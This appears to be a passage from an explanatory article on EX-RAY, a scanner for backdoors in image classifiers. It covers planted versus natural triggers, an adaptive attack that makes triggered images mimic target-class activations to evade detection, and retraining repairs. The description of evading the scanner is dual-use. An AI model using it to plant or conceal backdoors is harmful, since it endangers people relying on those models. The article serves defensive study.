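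Only the first of these triggers, such as a car and an aeroplane in the same picture, is clearly one that could appear in an unedited photo. The attacker adds the reflection digitally. The hidden-trigger attack conceals its trigger only in the training images and uses an ordinary pasted patch at deployment. Good results on "semantic" triggers therefore don't show that EX-RAY can handle in-distribution triggers in general.

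EX-RAY's reasoning does not require the trigger to be foreign to the data, however. If a hat made a model classify dogs as cats, EX-RAY should treat the hat as planted, because hats do not distinguish cats from dogs. It would probably struggle if the attacker had pasted hats onto correctly labelled cats and the defender's sample of cats included some of those pictures, because the hat would then be part of the difference between the two classes.

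An attacker can also choose a trigger that resembles the target class. In one backdoored TrojAI model, the trigger was a red polygon, and one of the main differences between the victim and target signs was border color, red on one and white on the other. EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural. Liu and colleagues also trained a model so that images with the trigger produced activations like those of the target class. At the strongest setting that left the model usable, a threshold that still caught the backdoored model also flagged 13 of 20 clean models. The model's accuracy was 82% at that setting, compared with 89% at the weakest.

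### Whether it matters that someone planted it

EX-RAY treats natural trojans as false alarms to remove. The 2022 survey, which all six EX-RAY researchers also worked on, describes them as just as dangerous as planted backdoors and counts missing them as a scanner failure.

The survey compares these triggers to software vulnerabilities. Most bugs are accidents, but companies fix them because an intruder can exploit a bug without having put it there. On this view, some of the 990 false alarms in the repository example are correct warnings about models that an attacker could manipulate, and the only mistake is to accuse someone of planting the flaw.

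Liu and colleagues argue that the response to a trojan should depend on whether someone planted it. Some natural trojans are inevitable because some classes look alike, so the model's creator shouldn't be blamed for them. In their view, a user can keep such a model and take precautions, but should not use one that somebody has sabotaged. The repair differs too, since a natural trojan may require better data. In a small test with five clean and five backdoored models, the researchers retrained each model to ignore the triggers they had found and then searched again. The average trigger became about five times as large in the backdoored models but only slightly more than twice as large in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy.

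The survey's own repair test was more encouraging. Retraining a clean model against patches reduced the patches' success rate from 95% to 27% and lowered the model's accuracy by two percentage points. But half a picture from another class still caused the model to misclassify images every time.

For someone who already runs a model and cares only about harm, the survey's position is more convincing. A trigger's harm depends on how reliably it works, how easily an attacker can produce it and what the model does in response, regardless of who created the flaw. A planted trigger may still be more urgent, because at least one person already knows about it and wanted it to work.

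For someone choosing between models, intent matters more. A buyer who rejected every model with a natural trojan would have rejected all 56 in the survey. But evidence of a planted backdoor is a reason to distrust everything else from the same supplier, since it may contain backdoors that no scanner has found.

In-distribution shortcuts can also do harm without an attacker. If a satellite image classifier uses playing fields to identify schools, it will mislabel a military base that has had a football pitch for decades.
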